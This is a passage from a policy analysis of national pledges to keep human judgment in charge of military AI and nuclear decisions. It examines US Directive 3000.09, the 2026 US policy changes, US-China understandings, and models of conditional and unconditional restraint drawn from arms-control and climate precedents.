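If Talmadge and colleagues are right, merely announcing a pledge does very little to make a hostile state believe it. A pledge that nobody believes reassures nobody, but it is also hard to exploit, because a rival cannot sensibly plan a war around restraint it does not expect. Mount finds that China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first does not affect American planning for a war over Taiwan or Korea, and expects planners in both countries to prepare for the other to use them first, whatever either government declares.

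A state that kept its pledge would make decisions more slowly, even if its rivals did not believe the pledge. A rival that delegated decisions to software for its own reasons would benefit from facing a slower opponent, even if it had not planned to. The state could make its pledge more believable by giving up the software altogether, but this would help an opportunistic rival as much as it reassured a fearful one. The state would need to know which kind of rival it faced before giving up much to be believed.

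American critics of no first use raise both problems. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, a former official of the first Trump administration calls such a promise implausible in the very kind of crisis where it would be needed, and warns that an American promise, if believed, could undermine US protection of its allies. A single adversary can't both disbelieve a promise and feel freed by it, but allies may take the promise more seriously than enemies do. Mount reports that allied governments lobbied the Biden administration hard against a no-first-use pledge.

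The main concern about adopting a no-first-use pledge, according to War on the Rocks, is that an enemy that believed it might think it could attack with biological or chemical weapons without fear of a nuclear reply. A pledge of human command has no close equivalent to this problem because it doesn't rule out any weapon or target. A state whose commanders make every decision can still retaliate with everything it has. Its allies might worry that it would decide too slowly, but not that it had promised not to retaliate.

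### A pledge that some states followed

Supporters of unconditional restraint argue that a leading state's promise gives other governments a text to adopt and makes those that refuse explain why. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests failed by this measure because the United States kept testing, but an American pledge about satellites did better.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the ground straight into a satellite. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way five months earlier, so the American promise did not depend on Russian restraint. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) cites a count of 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable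 by many parties". That seems right, because a shattered satellite leaves wreckage in orbit that several countries can track.

Canada made the same promise in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. In December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), a resolution calling on all states to refrain from such tests.

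These numbers make the ban look more successful than it was. The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) notes that only the United States, China, India and the Soviet Union or Russia had carried out such tests against satellites, so none of the six followers had. Of the countries that had, only the United States supported the resolution. SpaceRef lists China and Russia among the states that voted against it, and India among those that abstained.

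The gap between 155 votes and a handful of pledges also suggests that many governments found it easier to vote for restraint than to promise it. According to SpaceNews, Hyerin Kim of South Korea's foreign ministry gave a kinder explanation in June 2023, saying that states that had voted for the resolution but not made the commitment needed time to review its domestic effects.

There was never much danger that rivals would exploit this pledge. The United States gave up tests but kept its missiles, and it had already shown that it could hit a satellite. It also depends heavily on satellites that debris could damage, so it had good reason to stop testing regardless of what other countries did. If China or Russia had tested again, the debris would have threatened their own satellites too, and they would have learned little that the United States would have needed its own test to match. The pledge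 may have helped to build a norm, but it is weak evidence about a promise that requires a real military sacrifice.

### How the nuclear statements spread

More of the relevant states have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States told the NPT review conference that they would maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar statement, The Japan Times reported.

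In September 2024 about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI adopted a "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding text that repeated the three Western powers' sentence almost word for word. China did not adopt it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. But two months later, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people need to stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. India and Russia made their own statements in 2026. The Arms Control Association has collected the wording, which varies in an important way.

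| Statement | What people are to control | Does it cover the advice leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | All critical actions in "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not expressly |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
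| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

The statement by Biden and Xi left out the word "informing". As RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out, the statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both countries have been exploring AI elsewhere in nuclear command. A president who ordered a launch because software had misread a radar signal would have complied with the statement. The narrower wording may be why China accepted it after refusing the Seoul text, though China may also have preferred to deal directly with the American president.

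Russia's version is broader but vaguer. It promises "strict oversight" by the country's highest military and political leaders. The American commission on AI cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to authorise nuclear launches automatically. A government that switched on such a system during a crisis could argue that human judgment had been decisive, because a leader had chosen to switch it on.

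The American wording has also changed. In October 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 version adds "in all cases" but drops the reference to actions. This may be only a difference in drafting, but the earlier text seems to require a person at each critical step, while the later one could require only that a person be involved somewhere in the process.

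*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, September 2026) described a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. It also found that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces were racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems without an accountability mechanism. Both observations are consistent with the statements, which mostly do not restrict the use of AI in these systems.

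### The broader texts that large powers refused

Countries have found it much harder to agree on military AI outside nuclear launches. China endorsed the declaration of the first military AI summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but refused to endorse the Seoul text in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the final text, "Pathways to Action". Hiebert names the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that did not sign. The United States had endorsed the Seoul text less than eighteen months earlier.

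The United States moved the same way at the United Nations. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes two votes in December 2025. A resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had voted for the equivalent resolution a year earlier. China abstained, as did Poland, which was then leaving the mine treaty. A second resolution, on military AI more generally, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against that one too.

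The resolutions required little of states. The one on military AI arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, and the one on autonomous weapons encouraged states to finish drafting elements of a possible agreement. The states that voted against them therefore probably objected more to where the process might lead than to any burden in the texts.

The drafting takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. Most members have come to support the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun and colleagues report that members still disagree about what it means in law. Austria and Pakistan hold that the law of war already requires such control, while the United States calls it useful guidance, not a legal requirement. India and Israel question whether it would apply during design as well as use. In September 2025 a group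 of 42 members said they were ready to negotiate an agreement, and others replied that existing law was enough. The drafting group's mandate ended in 2026, leaving the treaty's review conference that November to decide what to do with its text. Because members decide by consensus, a single military power can keep the phrase out of any agreement, however many others have adopted it.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so the states that have stayed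 out of other texts would at least be present for the discussions. But the compact covers AI in general, so a government could support human oversight of AI while exempting its armed forces.

### Telling imitation from self-interest

Governments that make the same promise may be copying a leader, trading promises, or acting on interests they already shared. The order of the nuclear statements fits copying fairly well. In 2021 the American commission recommended that the United States commit itself publicly and then ask others to follow. It also reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that China would make the same commitment. Within five years, China, Russia and India had all made similar statements.

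The content of the statements fits self-interest better than copying. A government copying the Western text would presumably have taken over its demanding part, the promise about the information that reaches a leader. The Chinese, Indian and Russian statements do not clearly include that promise. They do include something almost any head of government would want anyway, because few would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Russia's sentence about oversight by the highest leadership describes centralised power at least as much as restraint.

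Pakistan is the best candidate for real imitation. It has nuclear weapons and was not one of the original three, yet it endorsed the Seoul text, which included the word "informing". But nobody has shown that Pakistan changed any plan or equipment as a result.

China's change of position in 2024 is better evidence for bargaining than for the power of example, because it came in a joint statement that Xi and Biden negotiated. The Biden administration had also been asking China for the change in public and in private, which a state that merely announces its own restraint may not do.

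The American record suggests that states stop copying restraint when it would limit something they want. In February 2026 the United States refused a general text on military AI, and three months later it repeated its nuclear pledge. No American government appears to want what the nuclear pledge rules out, whereas the general text concerned technology that the Pentagon was trying to adopt quickly. The seven countries that renounced anti-satellite tests by the end of October 2022 followed much the same pattern, since six had never conducted one and the seventh had satellites to protect.

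In a convincing case of copying, a state would give up a capability it wanted after another state had done so, and receive nothing in exchange. None of the pledges on satellites or nuclear command clearly meets that standard. The standard may be too strict, because a norm can also work slowly. Hiebert wants middle powers to develop a code of conduct for autonomous weapons now and preserve it until the major military powers see its value. The ban on chemical weapons eventually bound states that had once held large stocks, but it took several decades to reach its present form, which offers little reassurance to a government that fears losing a war in the next few years.

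If a major power pledged to keep human judgment in command of its campaigns, the first states to copy it would probably be those without software that could take command. They would give up little at the time, though the promise might make them slower to buy such software later. China and Russia would be more likely to follow if they had come to distrust machine commanders, or if they feared each other's or America's and saw a way to stop all sides from using them. An unconditional pledge could help in the second case, but only if China and Russia believed it.

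## Keeping the option ready: United States policy on autonomy since 2012

An American promise to keep commanders in charge would reassure China or Russia only if they believed it, and they would judge it partly by what the United States was buying. Hedging means keeping the equipment, plans and training for a forbidden option ready while the pledge is in force. A conditional pledge practically requires hedging, and an unconditional one often permits it. American policy on autonomous weapons has permitted it since 2012.

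### Preparing to match a rival

A state cannot credibly threaten to match a rival if it lacks the means to do so. Suppose a government promises to delegate campaign decisions once its rival does, but would need two years to detect the rival's delegation and eight more to buy the software, test it and train officers to use it. In the repeated game, the rival keeps its lead for ten years, so the threat deters it only if the rival's discount factor is at least 0.93. If the government has done the eight years' work in advance, the lead lasts only two years and a discount factor of 0.71 is enough.

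The rival can see some of this work but not the reason for it. How suspicious the rival should be depends on how many governments that mean to keep their word would do the same work. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance that the state plans to delegate regardless at 30 percent, and assumes that any government with such a plan would prepare. Seeing the preparations should raise that estimate to only 35 percent if 80 percent of sincere governments would also prepare, but to 68 percent if just 20 percent would.

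These figures are invented, but they suggest that hedging does more damage to an unconditional pledge than to a conditional one. A sincere government has much less reason to prepare under an unconditional pledge, so the same preparations look worse. But a government can reassure its rival a good deal by visibly not preparing, which a government with a conditional pledge can't do without weakening its own threat.

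### A hedge in daily use

The mustard bombs at Bari and the mines held for Korea were useless until someone ordered their use, but a staff that has planning software will use it for advice every day. The same program might advise one headquarters and in effect command another, depending on whether it can send orders without approval and whether officers examine its proposals. An administrator can change the approval setting in minutes, and officers can stop examining proposals without anyone deciding that they should. This kind of hedge can therefore turn into delegation while the government still believes it is only keeping its options open.

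An army that already takes such advice may therefore gain little from special preparation. But only a trial would show whether the software could run a campaign well. Exercises in which the software gave the orders would make the threat to match a rival's delegation more believable. The rival would also correctly see them as practice for delegation.

An unconditional pledge allows all of this if it restricts use but not development. President Bush's 1991 renunciation of chemical weapons ruled out hedging because he also promised to destroy the stocks. The American pledge on nuclear weapons applies "in all cases", but it does not prohibit building software that could recommend a launch. Whether a state can hedge depends more on which activities its pledge covers than on whether the pledge has a condition.

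### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive bans no category of weapon, but its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is unconditional on its face because the text never mentions what rivals do.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones and time the shots. For example, an operator might select a particular formation of enemy tanks and let the weapon set the order and timing of its shots.

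Before formal development, the three senior officials who review most autonomous weapons must verify that the design allows for human judgment. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or get more input from the operator. Before fielding, they must verify that tests, training and procedures have shown that people can exercise that judgment in practice. Military lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

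These rules leave considerable room to hedge. In most programmes, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do early design work on an autonomous weapon without senior approval. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. A weapon arguably still counts as semi-autonomous even if its operator accepts every target the software suggests without examining it, because the operator formally keeps the decision.

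The directive requires the full review for weapons that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and commanders need approval to modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption. But the directive covers only weapons, so no equivalent rule governs planning software that can either recommend a campaign or direct one.

In cases of "urgent military need", the directive also lets any of four senior officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. It does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The basic requirement for human judgment and the separate duty to conduct legal reviews would still apply under a waiver, but nobody would have to show the three officials that the weapon met the human judgment requirement. A rival's use of autonomous weapons could easily look like an urgent need, so the waiver gives the government a way to act as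 if the directive contained a parity clause.

### Work's unwritten condition and Kendall's doubts

In March 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things that happen faster than a person can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how best to compete.

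Work's remark comes close to a parity clause. He named an event that might change American policy, the arrival of a rival that delegates more to machines, but did not specify what evidence would show that it had happened or what the United States could then do. He did not promise to match the rival, and competing might have meant building more weapons or jamming the other side's. Still, a Chinese officer who heard him could reasonably have concluded that American restraint would last only as long as it did not put the United States at too great a disadvantage.

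Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was more doubtful about the restraint itself. That same year, he said that he did not expect every adversary to be as careful as the United States about killing civilians, and that the less careful side would be able to decide faster. In 2023, as secretary of the Air Force, he told the New York Times that insisting on individual human decisions would give an enemy a huge advantage.

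Kendall relied only on a prediction about how an enemy would behave, whereas Work was waiting to see what a competitor did. Officials who accept Kendall's prediction have a reason to loosen the rules before any rival has delegated anything, much as Russia did with its missile moratorium.

Despite both men's worries, the 2023 directive, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved, kept the central phrase about human judgment and added the department's ethical principles for AI. It also added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against other equipment. The change was narrow, but it meant that crews no longer had to be at risk for an exemption to apply. An unwritten parity clause evidently had little effect on the text for more than ten years.

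### Four ways a pledge can weaken

A government can erode its pledge in four ways: by revoking it, adding exceptions, reading its words more loosely, or acting against it while leaving the words in place. Revocation is usually the easiest to see, though Hegseth's landmine memorandum shows that a government can revoke a policy without announcing it. Contrary practice, such as routine approval, is the hardest to see.

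The directive is most open to looser interpretation because "appropriate" can mean so many things. Just Security notes that people already disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive's definition helps less if they also disagree about when an operator has really selected a target.

### From "appropriate" to "lawful"

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. He ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The strategy also set up a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The project covers the middle level of command, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

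The order on lawful use removed limits that companies had set, but it did not amend the directive, which the department's own staff still had to follow. A few weeks later the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have dropped its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

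During the dispute, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the safeguard on weapons would have barely constrained the department at the time. By refusing it, the department protected an option it said it did not want, which is good evidence of hedging.

The department also had a reason unrelated to autonomous weapons. A government that answers to voters may not want a supplier to decide what its armed forces can do, particularly if the supplier could withdraw the software during a war. A company's terms of use are a poor substitute for a national pledge, because the government can change suppliers. But a state that rejects an outside limit has to rely more on its own rules, and within months the President had ordered those rules revised.

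### The June memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

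In 2016, Work had spoken of a competitor that might be more willing to delegate. The memorandum's complaint about competitors treats this as already happening. The memorandum mentions human oversight only in that complaint, and it never uses the phrase "human judgment". It calls for AI systems that are "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander who watched software direct a battle and stepped in after a mistake would meet that standard, whether or not the commander had exercised judgment over the original decision.

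The memorandum also strengthened the January policy on suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, although the text allows waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and the associated guidance. That guidance presumably includes a Biden administration framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the President's nuclear decisions. The United States had repeated its nuclear pledge to other governments only weeks before. That pledge and Congress's statement of policy on nuclear decisions still stand, so the rescission removed one of three protections. A classified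 annex, also due within 90 days, may contain a similar ban, but foreign governments would have no way of knowing whether it does.

The Pentagon had until 3 September to issue the new directive, but by early December there was no public sign that it had. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so a revision could be in force with only a few legislators aware of it. The directive may also just be late. Until a new text appears, the 2023 wording is the only public standard, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" will survive.

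The annual review could matter more than the delay. A standard that officials must reconsider every year is a little like a pledge with an expiry date, since a rival can't count on it lasting much longer than a year. The argument for annual review is that AI changes quickly, so a rule written in 2023 may misdescribe systems built in 2026.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to the rush. In a letter of 12 June, he asked Hegseth how a revised directive would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons or as a result of AI targeting recommendations (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident so that the country hosting American forces would restrict the use of its bases or airspace. By this argument, careless delegation hurts the state that does it, so the United States has reason to keep its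 safeguards even if its rivals have none.

### Congress tries to fix the wording

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard harder to change by writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would essentially ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of" such judgment. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets.

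The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also tried to define what human judgment requires. People must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. These records could show whether an officer ever rejected a recommendation.

The committee drew on bills whose definitions are looser than they first appear. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that the committee partly adopted, requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene "when appropriate given system design". Taken literally, this could excuse a weapon whose designers had left out any means of intervening. The committee relied more heavily on a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which divides "appropriate levels of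 human judgment" into two levels according to how much danger a weapon would pose if it failed (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). This is a sensible way to rank weapons, but the levels don't define what the person in charge has to do.

Kelly's bill has a stronger provision on skills, which would regularly test operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and attack without the autonomous system. The committee's bill also includes an assessment of how AI affects the skills of military personnel. Such preparation hedges in the opposite direction by keeping human command available in case the software fails or a government wants to stop delegating. It would probably alarm a rival less than most military training does.

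Other parts of the same bill encourage faster adoption. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed" as well as "Requirements for human oversight of use of force". The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as intended, but the department's budget request would cut that office by two thirds. This could leave too few people to test whether weapons meet a requirement for human judgment.

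The wording may not become law. The House version would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and gives the department more discretion. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, reported that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed. By mid-September the two chambers had not yet negotiated a common text.

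### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth meanwhile began building an organisation around autonomy. In July he ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command. A four-star officer will lead it, and Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a separate service to get drones and robots to the forces quickly. Each military department is also to create specialist careers in autonomy. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth on the need for "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

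Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memorandum of 30 November the department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Creating a combatant command normally takes legislation, but according to the memorandum, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act. A good part of the command could therefore go ahead without Congress, whereas the limits on autonomy in the Senate committee's human-judgment provisions will become law only if Congress passes them.

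The command does not in itself breach any pledge. Remotely piloted drones can leave every decision with a person, and Hegseth justified the command mainly by the lessons of Ukraine and the need to adapt quickly. Its stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces at low cost, and does not mention handing campaign decisions to software. Many senators want something similar, since the committee's bill also includes a section creating a robotics command.

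It still makes the hedge more durable. An office that only studied autonomous weapons could close after a change of policy, but a command with a four-star general, a budget and thousands of specialists would have strong reasons to oppose new limits. Officers whose promotion depended on autonomy would help decide how much human judgment was appropriate. A rival could draw the same conclusion from the public organisation chart.

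### Sorting the events

Few of these events amount to clear erosion, and some may never do so. The table lists the closest match for each event and the evidence that would change that match.

| Event | Closest match | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, 2023 | Added exception | Proof that the 2012 rules already allowed it |
| "Any lawful use" order, January 2026 | Looser reading | Contracts that repeat the directive's standard |
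| End of the 2024 framework, June 2026 | Revocation of an internal rule on nuclear decisions | An equivalent ban in the classified annex |
| Order to revise the directive, June 2026 | None yet | A new text that drops or qualifies "human judgment" |
| Proposed cut to the testing office, 2026 | Contrary practice, if it happens | Another office taking over the tests |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, 2026 | Hedging | Doctrine that lets software direct operations |

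The evidence is thinnest on contrary practice, the route that matters most for campaign command. None of these documents shows how often American officers change or reject planning software's output. The department may know, but it has little reason to publish figures that would help an enemy or embarrass a commander.

Rivals' conduct was only one reason for the changes. The June memorandum cites competitors, but it also blames earlier American administrations for too much bureaucracy and for relying on single suppliers. The dispute with Anthropic was about who controls the software. A parity clause explains part of what happened in 2026, but a government that wanted AI for its own reasons would have done much the same.

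### The case that autonomy keeps the pledge

The administration maintains that it can adopt autonomy quickly and still keep people in charge. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum promises systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The memorandum adds that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

This case is fairly strong for individual weapons. The directive has never required a person to approve each shot. A commander makes a real decision about the use of force when they understand a weapon and send it into a limited area for a limited time against a known kind of target, even if the weapon then chooses which target to hit. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles may exercise better judgment by deciding in advance when the defences should fire than by trying to approve each interception.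 The department can also argue that American forces need experience with such weapons, if only to defend themselves against them.

Preparation may also make restraint easier. A government that knows it could catch up quickly has less reason to panic at a report that its rival has delegated, so it can wait for better evidence. An unprepared government might feel that it had to act on the first report.

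The argument is weaker for campaigns, where a commander can be accountable for a plan that software made. A campaign plan also contains many connected choices, and a commander who sees only the software's version may not be able to tell which ones matter. The department's case for campaigns would be much more convincing if it required staffs to develop at least one plan without the software and to record why the commander chose one plan over another. This would take time, and none of the 2026 orders requires it.

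## Pledges that combine both forms

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents apparently reached an understanding that covers military campaigns as well as nuclear launches. After their meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, so the promise, as he described it, is unconditional. But it requires little, because an officer could be "involved" just by pressing a button, nobody has defined "major", and launching an operation is only the first of many decisions in running one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government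 has explained how the understanding will work.

Officials may yet produce a fuller text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The drafters could combine a pledge that holds whatever the rival does with one that lapses when the rival cheats, in at least five ways.

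### A fixed line at nuclear use

The simplest combination divides the pledge by level of command:

> A person will make every decision to use nuclear weapons, whatever any other state does. People will also direct our conventional campaigns as long as our named rival keeps people in charge of its own.

A state gives up little by accepting the unconditional part of a combined pledge, and the condition protects it at the level where speed brings an advantage. American policy already somewhat resembles this, with a nuclear pledge that applies "in all cases" and a much looser standard for everything else.

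Governments have found it convenient to keep military AI and human control over nuclear use apart. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) recount in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an American declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear use when it first appeared in February 2023. The United States removed the promise before inviting other states to endorse the declaration that November, because consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion".

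In a war, the conventional and nuclear levels would be hard to separate. Suppose A's rival delegates, so A lets software direct its own conventional campaign. The software orders a strike on a mobile missile launcher that threatens A's airfields. If the launcher carries nuclear missiles, the software has taken a step towards nuclear war without using a nuclear weapon. Su and colleagues warn that AI could help guide conventional long-range missiles and track mobile nuclear launchers, which would give the launchers' owner a reason to use them before losing them. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan.

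Shared data make the problem worse. Some satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear commanders, and leaders guard against false warnings by waiting for two kinds of sensor to agree. If each kind gives a false warning on one day in a hundred, and the errors are independent, both will do so together on one day in ten thousand. But if a single program interprets the data from both, its mistakes will appear in both reports, and a president could act on them without breaking the nuclear promise. The risk of a joint false warning could then rise close to one in a hundred.

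A pledge that combines both forms works only if its unconditional part covers more than the launch order. That part could forbid software to choose any target connected with nuclear forces, and require at least one source of warning to reach the leadership without passing through the campaign software. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. But a firebreak needs a list of what to avoid, and no government is likely to tell its enemy which launchers and bunkers are nuclear.

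### Refusing to match, and saying what will happen instead

A state can also promise never to delegate, and announce a substitute response to a rival that does:

> We will not let an AI system direct our campaigns, whatever any other state does. If we find that another state has done so, we will strengthen our defences, help the states it threatens, and restrict its access to the equipment it needs.

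The 1991 American statement on chemical weapons took roughly this form. The advantage is that the state never has to prove a breach before deciding how to run its own army. But its response to a breach has to leave the rival worse off for cheating and make up for the state's own slower decisions.

The repeated game gives an idea of how large the penalty must be. B gets 3 in each period if it keeps people in command. If it cheats, it gets 5 until A finds out after k periods, and then 5 − s, where s is what A's response costs it in each later period. Cheating does not pay if

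3 ≥ 5 − s·d^k, or s ≥ 2/d^k.

With a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty must be at least 3.4 if A needs five periods to discover B's delegation, and 5.7 if it needs ten. Matching that delegation would lower B's payoff by 4 in the standard version of the game, but by only 2 if matching just restored equality. A substitute penalty can therefore deter B in cases where matching cannot, but only if it is large.

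Sanctions would not help A on the battlefield, where its commanders would still be slower. Extra interceptors, dispersed headquarters and larger reserves might help, because they reduce what a fast attacker can gain in the first few days.

The main weakness is that A may have little left to threaten its rival with. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from a rival that runs its campaigns on AI, but the United States took steps to tighten China's access to them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own. Losing access to the rest would therefore not hurt China very much.

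### Small steps that invite an answer

During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed another approach, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state announces a small conciliatory step, invites its rival to reciprocate, and takes the step on schedule whether or not the rival has responded. If the rival does something comparable, the state takes a larger step, though never one large enough to endanger itself. If the rival takes advantage, the state resists just enough to restore its position and then tries again.

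Each step is thus unconditional, while the sequence as a whole is conditional. Osgood's method is more patient than tit-for-tat, since the state may take several steps without an answer, giving a suspicious rival time to satisfy itself that they are not a trick. For AI in command, an opening step might be:

> For one year from 1 March, whatever our rival does, our corps headquarters will prepare one complete plan without AI in every major exercise. We will invite our rival's officers to watch. If our rival takes a comparable step, we will publish how often our commanders reject the software's plans.

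The best-known case came in September 1991, when President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most overseas bases and from its ships. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a treaty. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. It is hard to know how much this method contributed to the withdrawals, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and both governments had good reasons to want scattered warheads back under guard.

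A step small enough to be safe may reveal little to the rival. B's officers would learn that A's staff can still plan without software, but not whether it would do so in a war. The sequence could easily stop there, with each government waiting for the other to take a bigger step.

### The European offer of 20 or 30 percent

Climate policy has tested a pledge with a fixed minimum and a conditional addition. In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union made a "firm independent commitment" to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. Under the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007), the cut would rise to 30 percent if other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", but the leaders did not define either word.

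The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 produced no new agreement for 2020, so the EU kept its target at 20 percent, according to Climate Policy Info Hub. José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, said that "no one was interested in this offer", according to Climate Action Network's *That Was Then, This is Now*. The Commission judged that other countries had not met the conditions, EUbusiness reported. An attempt in the European Parliament to adopt the higher target failed, and the magazine Resources noted that Poland, the EU's biggest coal user, opposed it.

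The EU did better on the unconditional part of its pledge. The European Environment Agency found that emissions were 26 percent below the 1990 level in 2019, before the pandemic reduced them further. But this is only modest evidence for unconditional pledges, because Climate Action Network had already put the cut at 17.3 percent in 2009. The EU then had eleven years to cut less than three more percentage points to keep its promise.

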